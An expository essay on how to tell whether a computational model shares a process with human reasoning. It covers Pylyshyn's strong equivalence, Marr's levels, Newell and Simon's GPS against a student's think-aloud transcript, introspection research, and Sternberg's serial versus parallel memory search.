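# When a computational model captures human reasoning, and when a system built from linear algebra reasons itself

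## Matching answers and matching processes

A cognitive model is a computer program or a set of equations proposed to explain how people perform a mental task, such as subtracting one number from another, recalling a list or solving a logic puzzle. Psychologists and computer scientists have built such models since the 1950s. They usually test a model by giving it the same tasks as a group of people and comparing the answers. But a machine can produce the same answers as a person through a process that no person uses, so matching answers don't show that the processes match. This distinction matters more now that language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, hold conversations and solve hard mathematics problems by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Some researchers treat these systems as models of human thought. Others hold that the systems reason in their own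 right, whether or not they do it as people do, and still others deny both.

Different methods can produce the same answer, so the answer alone may not be enough to tell which method was used. For example, one way to calculate 12 × 13 is by repeated addition, starting with 12 and adding 12 twelve more times, passing through 24, 36, 48 and so on up to 156. Another is by partial products, splitting 13 into 10 and 3, working out 12 × 10 = 120 and 12 × 3 = 36, and adding the two to get 156.

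Other observations can distinguish the two methods of multiplying 12 by 13. Repeated addition takes twelve additions, while partial products take two easy multiplications and one addition. If 93 replaces 13, repeated addition takes 92 additions, but partial products still take three steps. The likely errors also differ. A person who loses count while adding will probably be off by a single 12 and answer 144 or 168, whereas a person who forgets that the 1 in 13 stands for ten will add 12 to 36 and answer 48. Both methods produce 36 and 120 along the way, so seeing those numbers does little to distinguish them, but only repeated addition also produces 144.

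The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), calls a theory weakly equivalent to a person if it accounts only for the person's outputs given the inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also gives the procedure that produces them. The two ways of multiplying are only weakly equivalent to each other. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, gives three conditions for strong equivalence: the same outputs for the same inputs, the same algorithm, and the same basic operations for the algorithm to run on. His example of a system that meets only the first condition, and only for short stretches, is ELIZA, a 1960s program that kept up a convincing conversation by fitting the user's sentences into templates.

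### What counts as one step

The condition about basic operations is needed because "the same steps" has no clear meaning until we define a step. A chip with a built-in multiplier can multiply 12 by 13 in one operation. Computers generally do arithmetic in binary, with special operations such as shifting a row of digits sideways, because this is faster for them than the method children learn at school. Pylyshyn uses the term "functional architecture" for the basic operations and the way of encoding, storing and retrieving information that a system has before it runs any particular procedure.

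Pylyshyn's chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* (1984) shows that two machines can give the same answers while differing in how the number of steps grows. When a program looks up an entry in a table on a machine that can fetch items directly by name, the number of steps hardly depends on the size of the table. A Turing machine, which stores everything in sequence on a tape, can imitate the program and return the same entries, but the number of steps grows with the square of the number of strings on the tape.

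Pylyshyn builds a test on that pattern. Two programs are "complexity equivalent" if the work they do varies in the same way as the input varies. Replacing a fixed sequence of operations with one larger operation doesn't affect the result of the test, but replacing a loop does if the number of repetitions depends on the input. By this standard, repeated addition and partial products are different algorithms, since only repeated addition loops more often when 93 replaces 13. Pylyshyn treats complexity equivalence as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence, because the work done by two different procedures might still vary with the input in the same way.

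The remaining question is which operations are basic in people. A regularity in behaviour may come from the architecture or from what a person knows. Pylyshyn illustrates the difference with an imaginary box that sends electrical spikes along an output wire. A double spike nearly always comes before a single one, except after one particular longer signal, when the order reverses. Anyone could write a program that reproduces this pattern. But the box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmits German, the pattern disappears even though the wiring is unchanged.

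The equivalent test for people is cognitive impenetrability, described in Pylyshyn's article *Computation and cognition* (1980). A function belongs to the fixed architecture only if a person's goals and beliefs cannot alter it. The best-known use of the test concerns mental images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it, attend to one place and then find another. People took longer when the two places were further apart, which suggested that mental images have something like spatial extent built in. Dawson recounts that Liam Bannon repeated the experiment and got the same result. But the effect of distance vanished when Bannon changed the instructions so that people had only to state the compass bearing of one place from the other. Pylyshyn's explanation is that people told to scan an image reproduce what they know about looking across a real map. The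 finding does not prove that images lack a spatial format, but it does mean that a program with a spatial medium built in could have fitted Kosslyn's times closely even if those times had a different cause.

### Marr's three levels

The vision researcher David Marr (1982) made a related division into three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the register computes and why. It adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers expect of a bill, since these expectations together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is how the register represents numbers and which algorithm it uses to add them. For instance, it may use decimal digits and add from right to left, carrying when a column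 exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device. A child adding on paper may use the same algorithm as the register but carry it out by quite different physical means.

The way numbers are represented affects which problems are easy. Multiplication is hard in Roman numerals, for example. In decimal notation it is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 and hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and in binary the reverse is true. So the problems that are easy for a model of human arithmetic that works in binary will differ from those that are easy for people, even if the model never gives a wrong answer.

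Repeated addition and partial products match at Marr's top level but differ at the middle one, which is the level that strong equivalence mostly concerns. The number of levels is not fixed, and Marr (1976) had earlier listed four in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, aligns the scheme with Pylyshyn's semantic, syntactic and physical levels and finds it both promising and misleading. For comparing a model with a person, the useful part is the distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it.

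### Evidence about the process

One objection is that strong equivalence seems impossible to establish, because psychologists observe behaviour, and weak equivalence is equivalence in behaviour. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone cannot decide between two models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn replies that different pieces of behaviour play different parts in a theory. A model of multiplication has to produce the answer "156", while the time a person takes, or a remark made halfway through, is evidence of how the person got there. A program that printed "4.2 seconds" next to "156" would be no better as a theory for getting the time right, because the time ought to follow from the number and kind of steps. Deriving the time from the steps requires a linking hypothesis, a stated rule that turns quantities inside the model into something measurable in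 people, such as "each addition takes about the same time".

Relative difficulty is the most widely used evidence of this sort. If a model and a person use the same procedure, the same problems should be hard for both. Dawson trained very simple neural networks called perceptrons to estimate the chance of a reward from patterns of cues. The networks did worst when rewards were rare and the signal was the presence of exactly one of two cues. People learning the same task were also less accurate in the conditions where the networks did poorly, and Dawson proposed the perceptron as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. The agreement is some evidence for a shared procedure, but it covers only a handful of conditions, and models that use different procedures can predict the same ranking of difficulty.

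Errors can be better evidence of a process than correct answers, because there are many ways to be wrong. Researchers including John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied children's subtraction mistakes, which at first look careless, and needed many detailed rules and subprocesses to account for them systematically. They did not time anyone or ask anyone to think aloud. Marr also used failures as evidence against an algorithm of his own, which he and Tomaso Poggio had devised to match the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain does not use it, and their later algorithm for the same computation fitted better.

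Intermediate states are the partial results on the way to an answer. Tracking people's eye movements while they do a sum can reveal some of these states, and so can asking them to think aloud. But people who think aloud leave steps out and sometimes report what they believe they did instead of what they did.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that behaviour will not settle the choice between rival models, and that mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain processes that realise them. Artificial networks are far easier to inspect than brains. A researcher can read every activation, meaning each number the network computes while processing an input, and can change it to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite an experiment in which Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular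 and plural from a language model's activations. The model became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which showed that it used the information. Finding the information in the activations would have shown only that it was present. Such experiments reveal how the machine works, but researchers still have to study the human procedure with the older methods.

### Systems built from linear algebra

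Several of the systems in dispute consist almost entirely of operations on vectors and matrices. A vector is a list of numbers, such as (3, 1). A matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. For example, the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) turns (3, 1) into (5, 1). Each number in the result comes from multiplying a row of A by the vector, entry by entry, and adding the products. The top row gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, and the bottom row gives 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1.

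Applying another matrix B, with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), to that result gives (2 × 5 + 0 × 1, 1 × 5 + 1 × 1) = (10, 6). The single matrix BA, with the rows (2, 4) and (1, 3), turns (3, 1) into (10, 6) directly, and it matches "first A, then B" for every other vector too. In the same way, one matrix can replace any number of purely linear steps. Fixed numbers added after each step likewise combine into one fixed addition at the end.

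A single matrix cannot compute some simple functions. One example is the one-of-two pattern from Dawson's experiment, in which a system has to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A matrix multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. To output 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), both weights have to be 1, but then the output for (1, 1) is 2 instead of 0.

A small non-linear step solves the problem. We multiply the input by the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), replace any negative number with zero, and add the two results. The matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), the replacement turns that into (1, 0), and the sum is 1. The sum is also 1 for (0, 1), but 0 for (1, 1). Without the replacement, the two numbers would cancel for every input. Neural networks have similar steps, called activation functions, between their matrices. Without them, extra layers would add nothing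 to what the network can compute.

A language model does this on a very large scale, in a sequence Millière and Buckner describe. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. At each layer, a step called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class". Further weighted sums and activation functions follow, layer after layer, until the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The program running the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training gradually adjusts the numbers in the matrices to improve the predictions.

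This account is accurate, but it does not reveal which procedure a given model carries out. It also fits the same network before training, when the output is noise. The small example above has the same limitation. If the rows of its matrix are changed to (1, 0) and (0, 1) and everything else stays the same, then for inputs of zero or more the network computes the sum of its two inputs instead of how far apart they are.

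Knowing a model's training objective does not tell us what process it uses either. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that language models cannot reason because they learn by predicting the next token and therefore do nothing else. They say this argument ignores later rounds of training, which optimise the model for other things, such as following instructions, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system. A model that learns to continue "12 × 13 =" with "156" satisfies its objective equally well by repeated addition, partial products or memorisation. The objective requires only weak equivalence with the text. It therefore does not guarantee that the model has found a good method, and Millière and Buckner point out that language models sometimes pass a test and then fail on a trivial variation of it. Proofs in complexity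 theory set limits on what a given architecture can compute, but finding out which process a model uses within those limits requires examining the trained model.

### Four claims about a model

Much of the disagreement about such systems comes from confusing four claims. The first is that a model predicts human answers. The second is that it uses the same process as humans, which is called strong equivalence. The third is that it sets a standard for good reasoning, so that people who depart from it are making a mistake. The fourth is that the model itself reasons, whether or not its reasoning resembles the human kind.

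A child who subtracts column by column and always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 45 for 52 − 17 and 55 for 81 − 36. A program that follows the same rule predicts both answers, but it can't serve as a standard for correct subtraction, because the correct answers are 35 and 45.

Another program predicts the child's answers equally well on two-digit problems. It subtracts correctly and then, if the bottom units digit is bigger than the top one, adds twice the difference between them. For 52 − 17 it computes 35, adds 10 because 7 exceeds 2 by 5, and prints 45. Nobody would propose this as the child's method, since it requires the skill the child lacks. So perfect prediction does not establish a shared process. It also does not establish that the predictor reasons, since a printed list of the child's answers to a worksheet, which does no reasoning, would predict them without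 error.

Among the other three claims, too, one can be true when another is false. A pocket calculator is a reliable standard for correct subtraction but a poor predictor of this child's answers. A machine might reason by a process unlike any that people use, in which case a study showing that it works differently from people would not be evidence against its reasoning. The philosopher John Searle (2002) draws a similar distinction between Weak AI, the view that a computer can simulate mental processes, and Strong AI, the view that having the right program is all there is to having a mind.

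Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, adopt the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level performance. They are right that this inference fails, as the two subtraction programs show. They also deny that today's language models are "cognitive", under a definition that requires structures like those of human cognition. Their conclusion follows from that definition, but it concerns only whether the models share a process with humans. It doesn't settle whether a system with different structures can reason.

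### Why a perfect copy would be useless

A model explains something because it leaves things out, which commits its builder to a claim about which features of the person matter for the task. Seeking strong equivalence by making a model resemble a person in every respect would therefore not help explain the person's reasoning. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener described the extreme case in 1945, in a remark that Da Pelo and colleagues repeat, when they wrote that the best material model of a cat would be another cat, ideally the same one. Similarly, a perfect copy of a person would multiply 12 by 13 just as the person does, with the same hesitations and slips, but a researcher watching the copy would know no more about the procedure than before.

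Da Pelo and colleagues place models on a range. Purely functional models, at one end, have to match only the outputs. Models towards the other end are under more and more structural constraints, which require their internal workings to match some theory of human cognition. To measure a model's position, they list the mechanisms that the theory requires, give each a weight so that the weights sum to 1, and add up the weights of those the model implements to get a total, S. The ratio of functional to structural design is then (1 − S) / (S + 0.01), where the 0.01 only prevents division by zero. A lower score means a more structural model. With four equally weighted mechanisms, a model that has three of them scores about 0.33 and a model that has one scores about 2.9. The score is only as good as the theory that supplied the list, and researchers who disagree about human memory, for example,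 will score the same program differently.

Whatever the measure, the researcher has to state the level at which the model should match. A procedural model of subtraction must account for the child's 45 and for the order of difficulty among problems, but it need not account for the firing of nerve cells or the time the child takes to write the digits. Pylyshyn's 1980 article adds a reason to set the level independently of the data. A model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any observations after the fact, and a theorist who may also decide afterwards which mismatches count cannot find out that the model is wrong.

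## The General Problem Solver compared with a student thinking aloud

By 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had devised the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they offered it as an explanation of how people solve such problems. They held that explaining behaviour means specifying a program of simple, unambiguous operations that generates it.

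The Logic Theorist mostly works backwards from the theorem it is trying to prove. Suppose the theorem is "p implies p", and the program already has "p implies (p or p)" and "(p or p) implies p" in memory. It first looks for a similar theorem that it could turn into the goal by substituting letters, and finds none. It then looks for a theorem of the form "A implies the goal", since proving A would then prove the goal. It finds one, but A is just "p", which is not provable. Finally, it tries to build a chain of implications. It has "p implies (p or p)", so it needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom.

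Newell and colleagues gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and then the first 52 theorems of its second chapter to prove. The program proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. It stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with all the earlier theorems in memory, took fifteen minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem, and failed with only the axioms.

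They argued that the most important evidence that the program resembled a person was that it found proofs. They knew the standard objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process". They answered that nobody had fully specified any other mechanism for the task except exhaustive search, which would have taken hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. A theory whose mechanisms can do the task has more support than one whose mechanisms might not work at all.

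This is a good argument against vague theories, but it is no longer convincing once a second working program exists, as with the two ways of multiplying 12 by 13. The other evidence was weak too. Like the program, people find a theorem easier to prove after helpful intermediate results, but the same would be true of almost any program that stores and reuses its results. Newell and colleagues had not fitted the program to human data, and the existing experiments on people used somewhat different problems.

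In *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the theory as it stood in 1970, Simon and Newell conceded that they had had only "slender evidence" for claiming that the Logic Theorist explained human problem solving. They now said that showing a program could solve the problems was only a first step. They still thought the program got one central thing right by searching selectively, using rules of thumb called heuristics. It typically examined about 50 branches for a harder proof, whereas the number of possibilities in a brute-force search would have been hundreds of digits long.

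### The student's transcript and the program's trace

Newell and Simon made a much closer comparison with their next program, the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Their paper *GPS, A Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961) sets a record of the program's steps beside the words of an engineering student working on the same problem. The student saw two expressions on a blackboard. In words, the first was "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", and the second was "not (not-Q and P)". He had to turn the first into the second using a set of twelve rules. He did not know that this was logic, and he called the sign for "implies" a horseshoe and the sign for "not" a tilde. He talked throughout, telling the experimenter which rule to apply, and the experimenter wrote up the result.

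Three of the rules matter for the opening of his attempt:

- Rule 6 exchanges "A implies B" for "not-A or B", in either direction.
- Rule 7, in the form needed here, turns "(A or B) and (A or C)" into "A or (B and C)".
- Rule 8 keeps one half of an "and" expression and discards the other.

GPS works with three types of goal. To transform one expression into another, it compares them and sets up the goal of reducing any difference it finds. To reduce a difference, it consults a table of which rules affect which kinds of difference, and sets up the goal of applying one of them. To apply a rule, it checks whether the expression has the right form, and if not, it sets up the goal of reducing that mismatch. This procedure is called means-ends analysis. GPS also ranks differences by difficulty and abandons a subgoal that is harder than the goal it serves.

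The student first wanted to eliminate one of the sides with rule 8, but changed his mind because he would lose either the Q or the P. The GPS trace follows the same course. The first expression contains R and the second does not, so GPS looks for a rule that deletes terms and finds rule 8. Applying it leaves an expression with no Q. GPS ranks restoring a term as harder than deleting one, so it abandons this attempt, tries the other half and finds the P missing.

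Next the student wanted to get rid of the horseshoes. He asked for rule 6 on both sides so that he could try rule 7, and the experimenter wrote "(not-R or not-P) and (R or Q)". "I can almost apply rule 7, but one R needs a tilde," the student said. Rule 7 requires the same term in both halves, but here one half has not-R and the other has R. GPS also chooses rule 7, uses rule 6 to prepare for it, and only then detects the difference in sign, which was there from the start.

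These matches are better evidence of a shared process than a correct answer would be, because they include abandoned moves. The student never asked the experimenter to apply rule 8 at this stage, so his commands alone would not show that he had considered it.

The student then said that he "should have used rule 6" on the left side only, and had the experimenter write "(not-R or not-P) and (not-R implies Q)" instead. GPS reaches the same expression, but by applying rule 6 in reverse to the right side, which turns "R or Q" back into "not-R implies Q". The program has no way to return to an earlier step and treat it as a mistake, so the student and the program are only weakly equivalent for this one line.

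Newell and Simon concluded that GPS accounted for the student's work on the task with five exceptions of varying seriousness. The clearest is the correction of rule 6. The student also considered both forms of rule 8 together and asked for rule 6 on both sides at once, whereas GPS handled these one at a time. His remark that the expression looked too complicated to work with at first has no counterpart in the trace. He tried rule 8 in his head but had the results of rule 6 written on the board, and GPS does not distinguish imagined moves from real ones.

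They also warned that they could not count the program's degrees of freedom, the independent choices that its builders could adjust to improve the match. The free parameters in an equation can be counted, but any instruction in a program might have been different, as might the order of the differences in the table. Simon and Newell later described a research strategy that included modifying a program after comparing it with people, to bring it closer to their behaviour. This is a sensible way to develop a theory, but it makes a close match to the opening of one student's attempt at one problem a weak test. A stronger test would be to leave the program unchanged and see how well it matches other transcripts.

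### Whether people can report how they think

The comparison also depends on treating the student's words as evidence of his thinking. In 1958 Newell and colleagues argued that thinking aloud is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is, and that what to infer from it is a separate question. A machine's builders can check how its printed record corresponds to its internal processes, but nobody can check this directly for a person.

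*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and that the real hint had not.

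Nisbett and Wilson also asked 52 shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel with or without certain descriptions. The descriptions had no detectable effect on the emotional impact readers reported, but most readers who saw them said they had increased it. Readers who had not seen them predicted much the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer questions about what influenced them from general theories about what causes what, which an outsider could apply equally well.

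Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective and that their data could reflect cues about which answers the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that their studies did not show that accurate reports of a process were impossible. Their questions came seconds or minutes after the event and mostly concerned the influence of a particular stimulus.

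In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied with a model of how people produce verbal reports. In this model, people can directly report only what is in short-term memory, the small store that holds what they are attending to. A person multiplying 17 by 45 may hold the intermediate product 315 there and can report it. A person adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 from long-term memory in one step, so there is no intermediate step to report. Practice can also remove intermediate steps from short-term memory, so experts may be able to report less of what they do than beginners can.

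Under this model, the reports that deserve most weight therefore come from people who say what they are attending to while they work. Doing so may slow them slightly but should not change how they do the task. Asking for explanations is riskier, because people then have to attend to things they would otherwise ignore. Questions asked afterwards can lead people to reconstruct their thinking instead of recalling it, especially if the question supplies the answer. Someone who remembers nothing about a subgoal can still say yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" A person who describes X without being prompted probably had it in mind.

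By this standard, many of the questions that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed could not have produced accurate reports. For example, experimenters asked people why they had taken much more electric shock than average. Their memories of the experiment contained no comparison with other people, so they had to guess. Ericsson and Simon found only one study that claimed a conflict between what people said while working and what they did. In that study, people stated a card-sorting rule correctly on 92.8% of trials but placed the cards correctly on only 76.8%. Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment and found that the rules were ambiguous when applied to the pictures on the cards. People put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

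This reply makes the student's transcript more credible, since he spoke as he worked and nobody asked him to justify his choices. But it also limits what we can conclude from the transcript, because in Ericsson and Simon's model people generally cannot report how they retrieve something from long-term memory. The student mentioned the unwanted horseshoes and then rule 6, but he did not say how the first brought the second to mind. The transcript is therefore good evidence for the order of his goals, but much weaker evidence that he had anything like GPS's table of differences and rules.

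Reports given afterwards can also be more accurate than Nisbett and Wilson's examples suggest. In the 2025 study *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people chose between options with several attributes and then reported how much weight they had given each one. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across experiments. Between a third and a half of the participants also gave a fully correct description of how they chose, two to three times as many as chance would produce. But this accuracy does not prove that they observed themselves choosing. As *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* points out, people might also get such answers right by inference, for instance from their own choices.

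### From hand coding to language models

Newell and Simon developed their comparison into a method called protocol analysis. A protocol is the transcript of what a person says during a task. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes their version in four steps. The researcher first works out how the person represents the problem and which moves they consider, then translates the transcript into a path through those moves. Next, the researcher looks for rules that would choose the same moves, and finally runs the rules as a program to see whether it reproduces the path.

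Analysing transcripts of people thinking aloud was very slow. Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* devotes 95 pages to one 20-minute transcript of a person solving DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, a sum in which each letter stands for a digit. Ohlsson, who used the method himself, needed 46 pages for a four-minute transcript. He estimates that a single solution could take 10 to 30 hours to analyse.

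Nobody found a good way to combine the results, which was a deeper difficulty. People often solved the same problem with qualitatively different strategies, and researchers cannot average strategies as they can response times. Ohlsson came to regard programs fitted to one person's individual moves as overfitted to "local and largely meaningless variations in data". This is a harsh verdict on a method meant to reveal individual thought processes, but it is consistent with Newell and Simon's own worry about degrees of freedom.

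GPS also failed as a general theory of human problem solving. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, three of each must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. James Greeno found in 1974 that people solved it in short sequences of forward moves, not by working through a stack of subgoals as GPS does. Ohlsson adds that GPS needed a new table of differences and rules for every type of task. A theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems could not assume that they had already learned the table.

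Most later researchers who collected verbal reports sorted the remarks into categories and counted them, which discards their order. Language models can now do this coding with little human labor. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026), for example, uses a language model to give each remark a single label. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025) worked with 44,038 pairs of transcripts and choices between gambles in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*.

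Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, kept the order of the steps. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph of the operations the player had considered. Of the 6,400 attempts, 4,947 remained after exclusions. About a fifth of the 6,400 were excluded because the players had said nothing relevant.

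Two of the researchers also coded 50 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other more closely than any of the seven language models agreed with them, though the best models came fairly close. Coding the full set would have taken 816 hours at the researchers' pace, but the model they chose did it in less than two hours for $74.

With a sample this large, Wurgaft and colleagues could also test whether thinking aloud changes performance. People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems and a silent group solved 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The people who thought aloud also took about seven seconds longer on average. But the same problems were hard for both groups, as Ericsson and Simon's model predicts. An earlier analysis of 94 studies likewise found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

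The graphs show what players tried, which a list of right and wrong answers would not. Players solved 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. The graphs show no attempt at division for 47% of those who failed on a division problem, though some may have thought of dividing without saying so, and a transcript would miss that.

Explicit subgoals, such as trying to make 12 because 12 × 2 is 24, appeared in only 9% of attempts. This does not necessarily count against GPS, which sets up subgoals constantly, because Wurgaft and colleagues included only subgoals that worked backwards from 24, whereas in GPS "apply rule 6" is also a subgoal. Their graphs represent every attempt as a search through possible operations, so they can show how people search but cannot test Newell and Simon's basic claim that problem solving is search. The graphs also cannot represent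 a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here."

Transcripts can also change which model a researcher arrives at. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write small programs to explain how each of 72 people chose between gambles. In one condition it received only their choices, and in the other it also received what they had said. Adding the transcripts improved the average fit to choices the language model had not seen, but the fit improved for only 59.7% of participants. For 69.4% of all participants, the best program with transcripts belonged to a different structural family from the best one without them. Many of these changes were from programs that directly compared the values of the two options to programs that first combined the gains, losses or probabilities within each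 option.

The improved fit suggests that the transcripts contained useful information about the choices. The change of structure is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues do not report how often the best program would have changed family if they had repeated the search with the choices alone. Some of the 69.4% could therefore reflect instability in the search, and the result does not establish that the new programs are closer to what people did.

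Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models, which can write out steps before answering. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares 1,346 human transcripts with the written steps of 15 models on the same problems. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (2026) applies the logic of protocol analysis to such steps. Researchers need separate evidence to determine whether the steps reflect the model's actual process.

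Even if easier coding lets researchers analyse more transcripts, people can report only part of their thinking. In Ericsson and Simon's model, short-term memory holds a record of thinking only down to steps of a second or two. Recognising a familiar symbol may take as little as 50 to 100 milliseconds and leaves no intermediate results in short-term memory, so a person cannot report how it happened.

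## Memory search and the limits of reaction times

People take about half a second to decide whether a digit was on a short list they have just memorised, and they cannot report how they do it. Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, tried to infer the process from response times. Eight students each saw a list of one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been on the list and another if it had not.

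The students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials. Any program that stored the list and looked up the digit would give the same answers, so we can learn almost nothing about the process from their answers. But the average response time rose in a nearly straight line with the length of the list, and was about 397 milliseconds plus about 38 for each digit. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for 120 test trials in a row, and response time again rose by 38 milliseconds per digit.

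Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, and that each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average. The 397 milliseconds cover everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. At this rate people check 25 to 30 digits a second, about four times as fast as they can say digits silently. The students reported rehearsing the list silently, but Sternberg concluded that this was a separate process that kept the list in memory.

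He also inferred that people check the whole list even after they have found the digit. If they stopped at a match, a "yes" answer for a list of n digits would take (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average and a "no" would take n, so the times for "yes" would rise half as steeply as those for "no". In the second experiment the two slopes differed by 1.6 milliseconds per digit, which was not significant. In the first they differed by 9.6 milliseconds, mainly because "yes" answers were unusually fast for lists of one digit. For lists of two to six digits the difference was 3.1 milliseconds, which was not significant.

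Sternberg pointed out that continuing the scan after a match could save time, though it seems wasteful. If checking whether a match has occurred is slow and interrupts the scan, it is better to check once at the end. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* uses the result to warn against choosing between models by their elegance, since the brain may not use the most efficient procedure.

### Why Sternberg rejected parallel search

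People might instead search in parallel, comparing the test digit with all the remembered digits at once. This would also take longer for longer lists if people answered only after the slowest comparison finished. The slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two, just as the highest of six dice is usually higher than the highest of two.

But the increase gets smaller with each extra digit. Suppose the time for each comparison is exponentially distributed, so an unfinished comparison has the same chance of finishing in the next instant however long it has been running. This chance per unit of time is the rate, u, and the average time is 1/u. If every comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, regardless of how many others are running, the slowest takes an average of 57 milliseconds for two digits, 79 for four and 93 for six. A serial search, which makes the comparisons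 one after another, takes an average of 76, 152 and 228 milliseconds.

Sternberg used a general upper limit on how fast the average time of the slowest comparison can grow when comparison times are independent. This limit does not assume that the times follow an exponential distribution. The students' times grew faster than the limit allows, so he rejected parallel search with independent comparison times.

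### A parallel search that takes the same time

The limit applies only if each comparison runs as fast alongside others as it does alone. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) recounts that he and several others found around 1970 that a parallel search can produce Sternberg's straight line if the comparisons share a limited capacity.

The serial search makes n comparisons one after another, each taking an independent, exponentially distributed time with rate u. The total time is the sum of these n times, so its average is n/u.

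The parallel search starts all n comparisons together and divides the same total rate u equally among them, so each runs at rate u/n. The chance per unit of time that one of them finishes is n × u/n = u, so the wait for the first to finish is exponential with rate u, like the first comparison in the serial search. The search then divides the total rate among the n − 1 unfinished comparisons, so each runs at u/(n − 1). Because the times are exponential, how long these comparisons have already been running doesn't affect how much longer they take. The chance per unit of time that one of them finishes is again u, so the second wait has the same distribution as the first. This continues until the last comparison runs alone at rate u. The total time is therefore the sum of n independent exponential times with rate u, as in the serial search.

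So the two searches have the same distribution of times, including the same average. For two digits, for example, the probability that the search is still running at time t is e^(−ut) × (1 + ut) in both.

With Sternberg's figure, u is 1/38 per millisecond. In a serial search of two digits, each comparison takes 38 milliseconds on average, so the search takes 76. In the parallel search, both comparisons start at half speed. The first finishes after 38 milliseconds on average, and the other then runs at full speed for another 38. With four digits, each remaining comparison runs at a rate of 1/152, then 1/114, 1/76 and 1/38 as the others finish. Each of these four stages lasts 38 milliseconds on average, so the total is 152, as in the serial search. After adding 397 milliseconds for everything else, the predicted response times are 473 and 549 milliseconds under either model. The chance that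 a search takes longer than its average is also the same under both, about 41% for two digits and 43% for four.

The result depends on reassigning the capacity. If each comparison stayed at rate u/n to the end, the average would be 114 milliseconds for two digits and 317 for four, and the line would curve upwards. With reassignment, the parallel search is like reading four reports by taking a page from each in turn, which takes as long as reading them one after another at the same speed.

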